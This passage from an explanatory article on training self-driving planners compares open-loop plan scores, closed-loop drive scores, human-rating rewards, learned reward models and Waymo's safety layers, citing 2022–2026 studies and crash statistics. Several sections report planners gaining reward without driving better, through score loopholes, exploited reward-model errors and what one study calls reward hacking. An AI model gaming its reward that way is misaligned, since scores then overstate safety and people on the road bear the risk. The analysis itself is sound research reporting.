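| 3 | 6.9 m | 7.1 m/s | 5.2 m |
| 4 | 5.8 m | 7.8 m/s | 3.3 m |
| 5 | 4.3 m | 8.5 m/s | 0.9 m |
| 6 | 2.4 m | 9.2 m/s | collision |

The first five plans contain no collision, but the car never reaches the point in any of them where it would brake. It then drives part of the sixth plan, which leaves about 21 centimetres of the gap.

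Training on plan scores covers only the state in the first row. Each training plan starts from a recorded moment, with the human driver's speed and distance from the car in front. The states in the later rows arise only from the planner's own driving, so training never gives low scores to the plans it makes there.

The example is harsher than the real test, where the camera shows the gap closing and a planner will often slow down in response. Most of the 90 events ended well.

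Imitation had already introduced most of the excess speed, and rewarding the plan score added only 0.06 metres a second. The measurements explain well why this reward failed to remove the fault, but less well why collisions rose from 7 to 11, because the added speed was so small. Something else in the planner's behaviour may also have changed.

Zhu and colleagues had already removed one shortcut from the imitation stage. A human driver's current acceleration shows whether the driver has started to brake, so a planner that receives it can slow down in response to that input rather than to the scene. To prevent this, they set the acceleration input to zero in half of the training examples and added noise to it in the rest.

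### Scoring the drive on recorded images

The remedy is to execute the plans during training and score the resulting drive. Doing this with generated video is slow, so Zhu and colleagues kept the recorded images and updated only the car's own state, such as its speed:

$$\tau_k = \pi(o_k,\, \tilde s_k), \qquad \tilde s_{k+1} = T\big(\tilde s_k,\; \tau_k^{[0,\Delta]}\big), \qquad \tilde s_0 = s_0$$

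Here *o* is the recorded image at step *k*, and *s̃* is the state the car has reached under the planner's control. The planner π turns them into a plan τ. The car drives the first Δ seconds of τ, and *T* calculates the resulting state. The car starts in the same state as the human driver.

Each training example works as follows:

1. The planner samples eight plans for one recorded moment.
2. The car drives the first segment of each plan, and the planner then replans from the state reached, with the next recorded image.
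3. The formula used in the open-loop test scores each resulting drive.
4. GRPO then uses these scores to update the planner.

A second term compares the start of each plan with human driving. The complete reward is

$$R = R_{\text{drive}} \times \big(\alpha + (1-\alpha)\,R_{\text{human}}\big), \qquad R_{\text{human}} = I \times \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{d}{1\ \text{m/s}}\right)$$

*I* is 1 if the drive contains no at-fault collision and stays on the road, and 0 otherwise. The distance *d* is how far the speed change in the first segment falls outside the range of human drivers in similar conditions, widened by 1 metre a second at each end. If human speed changes run from −0.5 to +0.5 metres a second, any change between −1.5 and +1.5 gets full marks, and a change of +2 gets half. With α at 0.5, a plan far outside the range loses half its reward.

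The margin is wide enough that an excess of 0.7 metres a second would usually cost nothing under the human term. Most of the correction must therefore come from scoring the executed drive, and the ablations agree. All four versions below started from the imitation-trained planner:

| Reward | Open-loop score | Success | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of the complete plan | 0.809 | 78.1% | 12.2% |
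| Score of the drive, recorded images | 0.763 | 94.4% | 2.6% |
| Score of the drive and human range, recorded images | 0.785 | 95.2% | 1.9% |
| Score of the drive, generated video | 0.779 | 93.0% | 1.5% |

Rewarding the drive instead of the plan raised success from 78.1% to 94.4%. Adding the human term raised it by another 0.8 points, which is two more successes in 270 test runs and could be chance. The term more clearly returned the open-loop score to its level after imitation training. After training with the full reward, the first segment was 0.07 metres a second slower than the car's current speed. Of the four planners, the one with the best open-loop score crashed most.

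Imitation was still necessary. When Zhu and colleagues applied the full reward directly to the released planner, collisions fell to 0.7%, but the car stalled in 14.1% of events and the success rate was only 84.8%.

Reinforcement learning trained only a small adapter on the layers that produce the plan, and all the original weights stayed frozen. It could correct the planner's speed but not how the network processes images.

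On the same graphics processor, one simulated drive takes 0.9 seconds with recorded images and 17 seconds with generated video. The published settings amount to about 25,600 drives, so on four processors the drives alone would take under two hours with recorded images and about 30 hours with generated video. *OPTED* (2026) instead reduces the amount of simulation by training a teacher with reinforcement learning on maps and bounding boxes, then using it to correct a camera-based planner while that planner drives. This matched the closed-loop performance of direct reinforcement learning with about a thousandth of the simulator interactions.

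Recorded images become less accurate as the car moves away from the human driver's position, and a car that speeds up at every replan moves away quickly. Zhu and colleagues therefore checked whether scores from such drives predict success in the generated-video test. They compared the released planner with two planners trained from it on plan scores. In events where only one of the two planners being compared succeeded, the drive score favoured the successful planner 73% of the time in one comparison and 69% in the other. The plan score did so 43% and 49% of the time, which is no better than chance.

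*Driving on Memory* (2026) gives some independent support to the idea that the car's own state is what differs between open-loop and closed-loop tests. It compares a camera-based planner with planners that have no camera. In a closed-loop test built from 14 NAVSIM scenes, the planners without a camera fell much further behind the camera-based one than they did in open loop. After the first plan, they no longer received the human driver's recorded motion, which they had relied on.

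### Where the effect did not appear

Zhu and colleagues repeated the experiment on NAVSIM with 180 events, and there the plan score did no harm:

| Training on NAVSIM | Open-loop score | Success | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 0.862 | 88.3% | 4.4% |
| Imitation, then plan score | 0.880 | 89.6% | 3.1% |
| Imitation, then drive score and human range | 0.865 | 90.9% | 2.8% |

Training on the plan score raised success slightly on NAVSIM, so it doesn't always make driving worse. The remedy did better by only about two events in 180. The imitation stage may explain the difference from the downtown result. It used about 21,800 examples on NAVSIM, whereas the whole downtown drive supplies only about 6,100 moments at two per second, including those reserved for testing. With more data, the NAVSIM planner may have had less of the excess speed that isn't reflected in the plan score, but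 speed measurements were published only for the downtown planner.

The downtown test is also small. Its events come from one drive in one city, and half of them were difficult for the released planner, so a 12.2% collision rate can't be applied to ordinary driving. Four seconds is long enough for the excess speed to add up, but too short to test whether the corrected planner later drifts out of its lane or gets stuck. The other road users cannot react, and no version of the planner drove a real car in these tests.

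### Released planners and NavSafe-∞

Zhu and colleagues also scored 13 other released planners on the downtown recording, in open loop. Nine of them had a failure that resembles the excess speed. When a queue of cars started to move, each of the nine spent at least half of the waiting moments planning to drive into the car ahead, which was still stopped.

ReCogDrive, AutoVLA and DiffusionDriveV2, all trained using reinforcement learning with benchmark scores, had the three lowest scores. DiffusionDriveV2 scored 0.646, while its imitation-trained predecessor DiffusionDrive scored 0.748. On extended comfort, DiffusionDriveV2 scored 0.23 and DiffusionDrive scored 0.88. This resembles the apparent fall in ReCogDrive's consistency after training on PDMS. The 13 planners differ in many other ways, so the ranking alone can't show that the reward caused the low scores.

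*BridgeSim* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies the same gap between open-loop scores and closed-loop driving. Zhu and colleagues cite it for two causes of the gap, images unfamiliar to the planner and a training objective that doesn't match the task. In the downtown events the objective seems to have mattered more, since correcting it was enough even with the old images.

NavSafe-∞, a 2026 benchmark by Yuxin Bao and colleagues, tests planners in closed loop with realistic camera images, using 280 scenes built around dangerous events in real recordings. According to Zhu and colleagues' summary of its findings, improving open-loop scores did not reliably make planners safer, and reinforcement learning on such scores could reduce safety margins to gain progress. This resembles Ye and colleagues' result more than the downtown result, where progress did not rise.

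Choosing plans by predicted score, without reinforcement learning, has a similar limit. Zhang, Leng and colleagues (2026), in *Early Readability of Trajectory Quality in Diffusion Driving Planners*, had the imitation-trained version of ReCogDrive begin 16 plans and kept the one to which a small predictor gave the highest predicted score. The average PDMS rose from 86.1 to 87.1. In closed-loop tests, the average driving score and progress also rose, but the safety results were mixed.

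A plan score can still be useful while the car is driving. *AutoAgent0* (2026) checks each new plan with a score based on PDMS and several other rules, and looks for a replacement if the plan fails. This raised success on NavSafe-∞ for every planner tested, without retraining any of them. The check applies to states the car has reached by driving, which training on recorded moments never covers. The system also has its own object detection and recovery manoeuvres, so the score accounts for only part of the gain.

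### Open-loop tests before a release

In *Continual Drive*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) examined how much open-loop tests help a developer decide whether an updated planner is better than the one in use. They fine-tuned two planners by imitation on seven groups of nuPlan scenes, one group after another, and compared each final version with the original.

The planner PlanTF's average distance from the human path shrank in 6 of 12 runs, but its closed-loop score was lower than the original's in all 12. In one run the distance fell from 3.56 to 3.37 metres, while the closed-loop score fell from 0.53 to 0.36. A developer relying on the open-loop test would have released that version.

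These updates used no reward, so the result concerns the test, not reinforcement learning. The closed-loop scores came from only 64 scenes, and for some runs the drop in score is within the margin of error. Open-loop error ranked the PlanTF runs in much the same order as the closed-loop score, so it was still useful for comparing updates with each other. But it did not reliably show whether an update was better than the original.

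### Nine-tenths fewer colliding plans, one point more success

At Meituan, a Chinese delivery company that runs self-driving vehicles, a reward that scored each plan improved the plans far more than the driving. *DriveAnchor* (Yan, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner that produces many candidate plans and a rule-based selector that chooses one. The reward is the number of a plan's 80 points that the vehicle passes before it hits a static obstacle or the edge of the road, or 81 if it hits neither. A plan with a later collision therefore gets a higher reward than one with an earlier collision.

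Training on this reward cut the share of candidates with a static collision from 27.2% to 2.9% in the first half of the plan and from 56.5% to 7.2% over the whole plan.

The company then ran 21,082 of its own closed-loop test cases before and after the training. The number of passes rose from 9,441 to 9,656, a net gain of 215. The new version passed 969 cases that the old one had failed, but failed 754 that the old one had passed. The net gain is very unlikely to be chance, but it raised the pass rate only from 44.8% to 45.8%.

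Part of the difference comes from the selector, which already rejected plans that failed its static-collision check, so many of the bad candidates that training removed would never have been driven. The reward also leaves out moving road users, and the gains were largest where static obstacles matter most. Of the 215 extra passes, 161 came from steering around obstacles and eight from turns at junctions.

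## Rewards from human ratings and from written reasoning

Fixed rules can be used to check whether a plan hits a pedestrian, but they are a poor way to judge whether the car yields at the right moment. Suppose one plan slows early, so that a pedestrian at the kerb can see the car giving way, while another slows a second later and stops just as safely. If both are comfortable and cover the same distance in four seconds, PDMS gives them the same score. The right moment to start slowing depends on whether the pedestrian wants to cross or is waiting for a bus. A person watching the scene can often tell which, but a designer who added a rule about when to slow would have to supply that information as an input.

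A reward can be based on people's comparisons between drives, as in Preference-Based Reward Repair. DriveCritic, by Yang and colleagues, trains a vision-language model on such comparisons to evaluate new driving. Waymo instead had people rate plans on a scale, and a formula extends their ratings to unrated plans.

### Three rated plans per scene

*WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) presents Waymo's open dataset for planners that drive from camera images. It contains 4,021 recorded segments of unusual situations, such as a falling scooter or a flock of birds on the road. PDMS is hard to apply to these segments because it needs the position of every obstacle. It also penalizes leaving the road, which can be the right way to avoid a crash.

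For each scene, a rater finds the moment when the car has to make a decision. A prediction model generates up to 64 possible five-second plans, and software narrows them to about a dozen. The rater picks three, at least one of them good. Each starts with 10 points and loses 2 for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 for unnecessary braking or inefficient driving. Raters can deduct more when faults combine.

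The Rater Feedback Score compares a new plan with these three at 3 and 5 seconds. For a car travelling at 11 metres a second or more, the tolerance at 3 seconds is 4 metres along the road and 1 metre sideways. At 5 seconds it is 7.2 and 1.8 metres. The tolerances shrink at lower speeds, to half these values for a car that is almost stationary. At each of the two instants, the score is

$$S_t = \max_p \; s_p\, d_{p,t}, \qquad d_{p,t} = 0.1^{\max(u_{p,t}-1,\;0)}$$

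Here *s* is the rating of plan *p*, and *u* is the new plan's distance from *p* divided by the tolerance, using whichever of the two directions gives the larger value. The final score is the average of the scores at the two instants, with a minimum of 4.

Suppose the best plan has a rating of 10, and a new plan is 6 metres ahead of it at 3 seconds and 5 metres ahead at 5 seconds. At 3 seconds, the distance is 1.5 times the tolerance, so the score drops to 3.2. At 5 seconds, the distance is within the tolerance, so the score is 10. If the other two rated plans are far away, the new plan's final score is the average of these, 6.6.

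The formula has no collision check, and its tolerances are wide enough to miss a collision. If the best plan stops 3 metres short of a pedestrian, a plan that stops 4 metres further on hits the pedestrian but can score 10. The minimum of 4 is also a problem when the score serves as a reward, because a sensible plan that resembles none of the three rated plans gets the same 4 as one that closely follows a plan rated 2.

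Xu and colleagues report that reinforcement learning improved Poutine, a planner rewarded with this score, much more than it improved AutoVLA, which was rewarded for staying close to the human path. Poutine scored 7.99 on the hidden test and AutoVLA scored 7.56. The two planners differ in their training data and in how they learned to write out their reasoning, so the difference in reward explains at most part of the gap. Poutine's reward was also the test score, which makes a higher score weaker evidence of better driving.

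### Two loopholes in the score

Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026), most of them at the Chinese carmaker Li Auto, used GRPO to train a planner on the score. In *Driving Intents Amplify Planning-Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, they identify two ways a planner can gain reward without driving better.

The score has two loopholes. It checks a plan only at certain instants, so a plan can swerve at 4 seconds and return by 5 without lowering its score. It also counts only the best match among the rated plans, so a planner can settle on whichever highly rated plan is easiest to copy, even if raters preferred another.

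Lu and colleagues closed the first loophole by scoring the plan at every second from 1 to 5. For the second, they replaced the maximum with a weighted sum:

$$R_t = \sum_p w_p\, s_p\, d_{p,t}, \qquad w_p = \frac{e^{\kappa s_p}}{\sum_q e^{\kappa s_q}}$$

The weights *w* depend only on the ratings, so the planner cannot change them by moving towards an easy plan. The setting κ determines how strongly the weights favour the top rating. With ratings of 10, 8 and 4 and κ at 0.3, the weights are 58%, 32% and 10%. If the three plans are far apart, copying the best gives a reward of 5.8 and copying the second-best gives 2.6, compared with 10 and 8 under the original score. The second-best plan's reward therefore falls from 80% of the best plan's reward to 44%.

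The sum can also reward a plan for going between two highly rated paths. Suppose raters give 10 both to passing some debris on the left and to passing it on the right. A plan that drives straight over the debris can be within the tolerance of both paths at 5 seconds and so receive both shares.

Lu and colleagues trained on 338 rated scenes and tested on another 100, using the original score for the test:

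| Training reward | Best test score |
|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 7.696 |
| Original score | 7.990 |
| Every second, best match only | 7.965 |
| 3 and 5 seconds, fixed weights (κ = 1) | 8.147 |
| Every second, fixed weights (κ = 1) | 8.130 |
| Every second, fixed weights (κ = 0.3) | 8.211 |

The improvement over the original score came from the fixed weights. Scoring every second made almost no difference, but this test could hardly have shown a benefit because it skips the same moments as the original reward. The table therefore doesn't show whether the planner stopped drifting between the scored moments. The gains are probably somewhat too high, because the researchers also used the 100 test scenes to choose the best checkpoint from each training run.

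Varied plans mattered about as much as the changed reward. For each scene, Lu and colleagues sampled 16 plans, two for each of eight intentions, such as turning left, changing lanes or slowing down. When all 16 plans shared one intention, the best test score was 7.992, even with the changed reward. In one such run, the score on the training scenes kept rising while the test score fell. Lu and colleagues call this reward hacking, but with only 338 training scenes, the planner may instead have memorized which plans scored well in each.

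### A reward model in place of the simulator

Human ratings cover only a few hundred scenes, and simulators are slow or need detailed labels. A trained reward model can score any plan from the camera images alone. In *IRL-VLA*, Jiang, Heng and colleagues (2025) built one at Bosch to replace the NAVSIM simulator during reinforcement learning.

The model receives the images and a plan, and predicts eight of the nine terms in EPDMS, NAVSIM's extended score. It omits extended comfort, which would take two simulations per scene. Jiang and colleagues trained it on plans that the simulator had scored. To include bad plans as well as good ones, they used unfinished plans from the diffusion process, typical human paths from other scenes, and scenes with the car moved to a different starting position. They then trained the planner with PPO on the predicted scores.

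| IRL-VLA on NAVSIM's difficult scenes | Imitation only | With reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| No at-fault collision | 98.3 | 96.9 |
| On the road | 92.4 | 91.3 |
| Time to collision | 97.1 | 96.2 |
| Progress | 83.9 | 96.2 |
| Extended comfort | 76.0 | 72.4 |
| EPDMS | 74.4 | 74.9 |

The planner drove much farther and became slightly less safe, with a net gain of half a point. The drop in the collision score amounts to about two of the 136 test scenes and could be chance, but the rise in progress is too large to be chance. The gain also depended on how strongly training kept the planner close to human driving. Jiang and colleagues tried three strengths of this constraint, and only one beat imitation alone.

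A planner trained on predicted scores can exploit the reward model's mistakes. Suppose eight plans are equally good, but the model overrates one by 0.1. GRPO or PPO will reinforce that plan, and if the error recurs in similar scenes, the planner will produce more plans like it. These plans may differ from the ones the model was trained on, which would make the model's predictions even less reliable. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that a learned reward is "prone to approximation errors" and chose PPO partly for its stability, but more stable updates don't correct such errors.

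The results don't show whether this happened. The score itself may be responsible, because training on NAVSIM's actual score also made Ye and colleagues' planner drive farther and crash more. Another possible cause is the published formula, which adds the predicted terms, whereas EPDMS multiplies by the collision term. If training used the sum, a plan that crashes could keep most of its reward. A comparison with a planner trained on the simulator's own scores would help separate these causes.

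### Alpamayo: a reward for the explanation

NVIDIA's Alpamayo models write a short explanation before they plan, for example that the car should slow down because a pedestrian is crossing. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) describes two connected networks. The first, a vision-language model, processes the camera images and the car's recent motion, then writes the explanation. The second refines random numbers into a plan and can use the first network's internal signals for the images, the motion and the explanation. The plan can therefore depend on the explanation, but it can also depend on the car's recent motion without using the explanation.

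Wang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Alpamayo-R1*, use three rewards to improve the explanation and tie it to the plan:

- **Reasoning quality.** A large reasoning model grades whether the explanation gives the right decision and the right causes.
- **Agreement.** Software translates the plan into simple actions such as braking or steering left, and gives 1 if they match the explanation and 0 if they don't.
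- **The plan itself.** The reward falls with distance from the human path, with collisions and with jerky motion.

Reinforcement learning reportedly improved the graded quality of the reasoning by 45% and its agreement with the plan by 37%. Both measures are close to what training rewarded, so the gains are better evidence that training worked as intended than that the car drives better. The agreement reward can also miss unsafe driving. If the explanation is that the car should slow for a pedestrian, a plan that slows from 30 to 20 km/h agrees with it, even if the car then hits the pedestrian.

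Alpamayo 1.5 has the same architecture and, according to *VLADriveBench* (2026), includes reinforcement learning to align reasoning and action. Alpamayo 2 is the latest version. Independent tests of both versions show how much the explanation influences the driving.

A planner can get a good Rater Feedback Score without written reasoning. The planner in *NoRD* (2026) writes no reasoning and scores 7.71 on Waymo's hidden test, above AutoVLA. *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (2026) lists SimWAM, the planner Toyota's researchers adapted, at 7.84.

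### Adding a pedestrian to a real scene

*ReactBench-AD* (Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues, 2026) tested whether planners react to a hazard in their path. The researchers inserted a crossing pedestrian, a standing pedestrian or a stationary car into real camera images, at the point the human driver's front bumper reached 0.5 to 2 seconds later. The original and edited versions of each scene differ only in the pixels of the object and its shadow, so any change in the plan comes from the object.

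They checked both plans against the object. The plan from the original images shows what would happen if the planner ignored the hazard, and the difference between the two measures its reaction. These are the increases in the share of safe plans, in percentage points, when the car had 2 seconds before impact:

| Planner and scenes | Crossing pedestrian | Standing pedestrian | Stationary car |
|---|---|---|---|
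| Alpamayo 1.5, NVIDIA scenes | 35.1 | 35.7 | 25.7 |
| Alpamayo 2, NVIDIA scenes | 34.1 | 15.9 | 25.2 |
| Alpamayo 1.5, NAVSIM scenes | 8.7 | 17.6 | 28.8 |
| Alpamayo 2, NAVSIM scenes | 8.4 | 12.3 | 22.4 |
| AutoVLA, NAVSIM scenes | 0.9 | 1.0 | 3.3 |
| DriveWAM, NAVSIM scenes | 0.1 | 2.1 | 5.6 |
| SimWAM, NAVSIM scenes | 0.2 | 0.7 | 2.3 |
| ReCogDrive, NAVSIM scenes | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.9 |

The Alpamayo models react much more than the others, but 62% of plans were unsafe even in the best case, which was Alpamayo 1.5 with a standing pedestrian. Most of these crashes were avoidable. Stopping within that distance from a steady 40 km/h, the highest speed in the test, takes a deceleration of about 2.8 metres per second squared, well within a car's normal braking. Poor image editing is also unlikely to explain the results, because a standard object detector found the inserted object in 99.3% of the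 images. The Alpamayo models were at a further disadvantage on NAVSIM because its cameras and frame timing differ from those they were trained on.

For pedestrians, the Alpamayo models' explanations usually changed to slowing or stopping and mentioned the person, so the failure came after the reasoning. For stationary cars, the reasoning was often wrong too. Alpamayo 1.5 described the car as stationary in only 33% of cases, and Alpamayo 2 in 24%.

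Alpamayo 2 is not clearly better than Alpamayo 1.5. The two recognized a standing pedestrian about equally often, but by the last half second of the plan, Alpamayo 1.5 was 13.0 km/h slower than in the original scene and Alpamayo 2 was only 7.7 km/h slower.

Theodoridis and colleagues then swapped the explanations between the original and edited scenes. Showing the planner the object made its plans safer than giving it an explanation that mentioned the object. When the object was visible, the right explanation helped somewhat, but most plans still ended in a collision, even when the researchers added an explicit instruction to stop.

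### Perceiving a hazard without braking for it

*Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (Cercola, Luo and colleagues, 2026) examines the internals of Alpamayo 1.5 to find where its failure to react to obstacles arises. In the CARLA simulator, with stationary obstacles 8 to 30 metres ahead, 58.1% of the model's plans ran into them. Yet a simple classifier could detect almost perfectly from the model's internal image signals whether an obstacle was there, so the information was available, though this doesn't show that the planner used it.

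The next experiment removed or changed one input at a time on real recordings. Removing the car's recent motion changed the planned distance about ten times as much as blanking the cameras did, and swapping the explanation had the least effect. In a separate simulated test, turning a stopped car sideways across the lane raised the share of explanations that called for a stop from 10% to 99%, but the planned distance barely changed, increasing by 41 centimetres.

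In 24 simulated drives where the car had to brake for a vehicle that stopped ahead, Alpamayo 1.5 slowed by about 2 metres a second but still hit the vehicle in 13, even with replanning. These collisions happened even though reinforcement learning had already rewarded agreement between the model's reasoning and its actions. Without the same test on a version that lacked this training, it is unclear whether the reward helped a little or not at all.

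Cercola and colleagues showed that the planner could brake by adding a penalty for passing a safe stopping point while the network refined its plan, without changing any weights. When they supplied the obstacle's exact position, the penalty cut the share of colliding plans from 58.1% to 14.5%, and all 24 drives ended without a collision. They could also estimate the position from the model's own image signals, but an estimator built for the CARLA simulator failed in another simulator with more realistic images.

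### Why more reinforcement learning may not teach braking

Training on ordinary driving can weaken reactions to hazards. Theodoridis and colleagues compared ReCogDrive's successive training stages at speeds below 20 km/h, with a stationary car 2 seconds ahead. The increase in safe plans was 10.4 points after its vision-language model learned to drive, 4.9 after imitation learning and 3.3 after reinforcement learning on PDMS. Over the same stages, PDMS rose from 84.1 to 90.8. Most of the decline in safe reactions came before reinforcement learning, but the reward did not reverse it.

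Adding hazards to the reinforcement learning scenes would probably not be enough. The researchers sampled 32 plans from the imitation-trained version of ReCogDrive in each of 300 such scenes. Only 1.3% of these groups of 32 would have reinforced a safe plan, because the planner almost never produced one.

They instead calculated plans that kept the human path but braked before the object, and trained ReCogDrive to imitate them. To stop ReCogDrive from braking at any edited image, they also included scenes with the object beside the path. They froze the vision-language model and trained only the layers that produce the plan. Averaged over all distances, the increase in safe plans rose from 0.5 to 41.4 points, while PDMS fell only from 86.2 to 86.0. In unedited images of real stationary vehicles, with only the car's reported speed changed, the share of safe plans rose from 6.8% to 54.2%.

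## Waymo: a collision penalty in training and a separate check on the road

ReCogDrive learned to brake for obstacles from examples, after training on a reward had failed to teach it. Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project and now runs driverless taxis in several US cities, combined the two methods in a 2022 experiment. The planner learned mostly from recorded human driving, and the reward covered only collisions and leaving the road. Waymo published that reward, but not the one it uses for its current cars, which have driven more than 200 million miles on their own.

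### Two penalties added to imitation

Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, trained a planner that issues a steering and acceleration command at each step. Its input includes the state of nearby vehicles, points that trace the road, the traffic lights and the goals along the route, as Waymo's perception system recorded them, but no images. The reward presumably uses the same recordings, so if the perception system missed an object, the object would be absent from the planner's input and the planner would get no penalty for hitting it.

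Training maximizes the sum of two terms:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\Big] \;+\; \lambda\;\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\big[\log \pi(a \mid s)\big]$$

The first term is the expected return in simulation. The second is the average log-probability that the planner gives to the human driver's actions in the recordings *D*, and λ sets its weight. In practice, the researchers alternated between the two kinds of update, with eight reinforcement learning updates for every imitation update. Both terms guide the planner in common situations, but the reward has more influence in rare ones because the recordings contain few examples of them.

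The reward itself is short:

$$R = \min(d_{\text{vehicle}} - 1,\; 0) \;+\; \text{clip}(-1 - d_{\text{edge}},\; -2,\; 0)$$

Here *d* with the label "vehicle" is the distance in metres to the nearest other vehicle, and *d* with the label "edge" is the distance to the edge of the road, which is negative while the car is on the road. A car more than a metre from both gets 0. It gets −0.5 at every step while it is half a metre from a parked van, and −1 if it touches the van. A car on the edge of the road gets −1, and one a metre beyond it gets −2.

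The reward has no term for progress, lanes, traffic lights or comfort. It could omit them because the planner also learned by imitating human drivers, who keep to their lanes, stop at red lights and reach their destinations. A planner trained on the reward alone swerved, accelerated abruptly and covered 71% of the human driver's distance. Imitation also kept the car near the recorded path, which matters because the other road users replayed their recorded movements and could not react to the car.

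The reward covers few outcomes, but it gives feedback on every close pass as well as crashes. When the researchers replaced it with a flat penalty of −1 for colliding or leaving the road, the planner failed more often.

### Fewer failures in the hardest scenes

The data came from more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco, cut into ten-second segments. To find difficult segments, the researchers used a classifier that predicts whether one of Waymo's planners would crash or nearly crash if it drove the segment again in simulation. People had labelled about 86,000 examples to train the classifier. The researchers then ranked four million segments and took the hardest 1%, 10% and 50%.

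A run counts as a failure if the car hits something or leaves the road at any moment. These are the results after training on the hardest 10% of segments, averaged over three training runs:

| Training | Failures, hardest 1% | Failures, hardest 10% | Failures, unselected scenes | Distance compared with the human driver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation, open loop | 5.79% | 3.45% | 3.64% | 98% |
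| Imitation, closed loop | 4.21% | 2.57% | 2.45% | 97% |
| Reward only | 4.33% | 4.11% | 5.60% | 71% |
| Imitation and reward | 2.59% | 2.01% | 2.81% | 88% |

In the hardest 1% of scenes, adding the reward cut failures by 38% compared with the better imitation method, from about 51 to 31 in 1,200 tests. In unselected scenes, closed-loop imitation did slightly better without the reward, though the difference is within the variation between training runs. (The unselected scenes come from a different set of recordings, so the failure rates are not comparable across columns.)

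The planner with the reward also covered less ground, 88% of the human distance compared with 97% for the planner without it. Some of its safety may come from meeting fewer hazards in ten seconds. Lu and colleagues found that a small extra reward for progress made the car go considerably farther with little loss of safety, while a large one made its driving worse.

The researchers also sorted a sample of 80 failures by type, apparently 40 from each of the two best planners:

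| Type of failure | Imitation, closed loop | Imitation and reward |
|---|---|---|
| Clipping an object at the side | 16 | 8 |
| Leaving the road | 8 | 2 |
| Driving into another vehicle | 8 | 7 |
| Collision after entering the wrong lane or merging badly | 0 | 7 |
| Collision after running a red light | 2 | 1 |
| Replayed vehicle hits the car | 6 | 15 |

These counts show only the mix of failures; the planner with the reward failed less often overall. The mix fits a reward whose penalty builds up with time spent too close to an obstacle. A car that passes a parked van too closely loses reward the whole time it is alongside, but one that approaches a stationary van at 10 metres a second covers the last metre in a tenth of a second, so it gets almost no penalty before the impact.

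The discount factor of 0.92 adds to this. If the planner acts at the recordings' rate of 15 times a second, a penalty two seconds away keeps only 8% of its weight. The reward was therefore better suited to teaching the car to leave room at the side than to brake early. It also had no term for lanes, which may be why lane failures occurred.

### What Waymo has disclosed about its current system

The 2022 planner had no separate safety check, and the researchers left a fallback layer to future work. Waymo's current cars have such a check. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a single large model that the company adapts for three jobs. The Driver proposes plans, the Simulator creates traffic and sensor data, and the Critic grades driving. These large versions are too slow to run in a car or to simulate hundreds of millions of miles, so Waymo trains smaller ones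 to imitate them.

Waymo uses reinforcement learning in the Simulator, where the Driver receives rewards or penalties for its actions. A second loop covers real driving. The Critic flags poor driving in the fleet's records, Waymo generates better alternatives as training examples, and the Critic checks in simulation that the fault is fixed.

Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (August 2026) calls replayed traffic insufficient because it does not react to what the car does. The 2022 experiment had this weakness, and replayed vehicles caused 15 of the 40 failures sampled from its best planner. In the current Simulator, other road users respond when the car brakes or swerves, and Waymo says this makes reinforcement learning possible.

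The Critic covers safety, traffic law, smoothness and comfort, much more than the two penalties of 2022 did. But Waymo uses it to help find faults, train the Driver and confirm repairs, so a fault that it doesn't detect could be missed at all three stages. Waymo acknowledges that with a weak Critic, the Driver risks "grading its own homework". Reports from riders, local communities and Waymo's engineers can also reveal faults that the Critic misses.

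On the road, a separate layer examines every plan the Driver proposes. Waymo says this layer checks plans against physical limits and traffic laws and acts as a "hard backstop" if a plan breaks a limit or risks a collision. It resembles the hard constraints that Mobileye proposed in 2016, but Waymo's layer is itself based on AI and uses techniques such as reinforcement learning. Nobody can prove the layer correct from a formula, the way Mobileye could with its rule for the distance to the car in front.

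The check may also share some of the Driver's errors. According to Waymo's 2025 description, the model that generates plans also produces signals for validating them.

Waymo hasn't published a reward function for this system. It also hasn't disclosed how the Critic's grades become rewards, whether a reward applies to one action, a plan or a whole drive, or how large the penalty for a collision is compared with the penalty for a delay. Knox and colleagues' checks need these details, so an outsider can't calculate the crash rate above which the reward would favor not driving.

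Waymo also doesn't specify whether reinforcement learning adjusts only the planner's weights or also those of the layers that process sensor data. The model's design allows training signals to pass back to those layers, so the reward could in principle improve perception.

### 64 crashes in 50 million miles

The best independent evidence on Waymo's crash rate comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body that insurers fund. Its study *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in the same areas and years, and found that the Waymo cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile.

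The comparison is difficult because self-driving companies have had to report even minor scrapes to the government, while people leave around half of all crashes unreported. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), researchers dealt with this by judging which of the companies' crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They took the crash reports filed from 2021 to 2024, removed duplicates, crashes off public roads and cases where the automation was not engaged, and read the descriptions of the remaining 736 crashes.

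About 22% passed that test, including 64 crashes of driverless Waymo cars, which had travelled about 50 million miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. At the human rate, the same distance would have produced about 203 crashes.

With 64 crashes, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 60% to 76% given chance alone. The judgment about what people would report adds uncertainty in both directions. The result also varied by city. Waymo had 76% fewer crashes than people in Phoenix, 71% fewer in Los Angeles and 35% fewer in San Francisco. In Austin, its rate was 4% higher, but the sample was small. Even so, it is unlikely that Waymo's cars crashed as often as people did over the whole area.

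Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* (2026) gives a reduction of roughly 65% "last year". The study reported 68%, and its data end in 2024, before the incidents that led to Waymo's recalls over school buses, floods and closed roads.

Waymo's own figures point the same way. It claims a more than tenfold reduction in crashes with serious injuries. For crashes with any reported injury, Waymo compares its count with the number it would expect from human drivers:

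| Type of injury crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at junctions | 262 | 10 |
| One vehicle running into another from behind | 102 | 57 |
| With a pedestrian | 66 | 5 |
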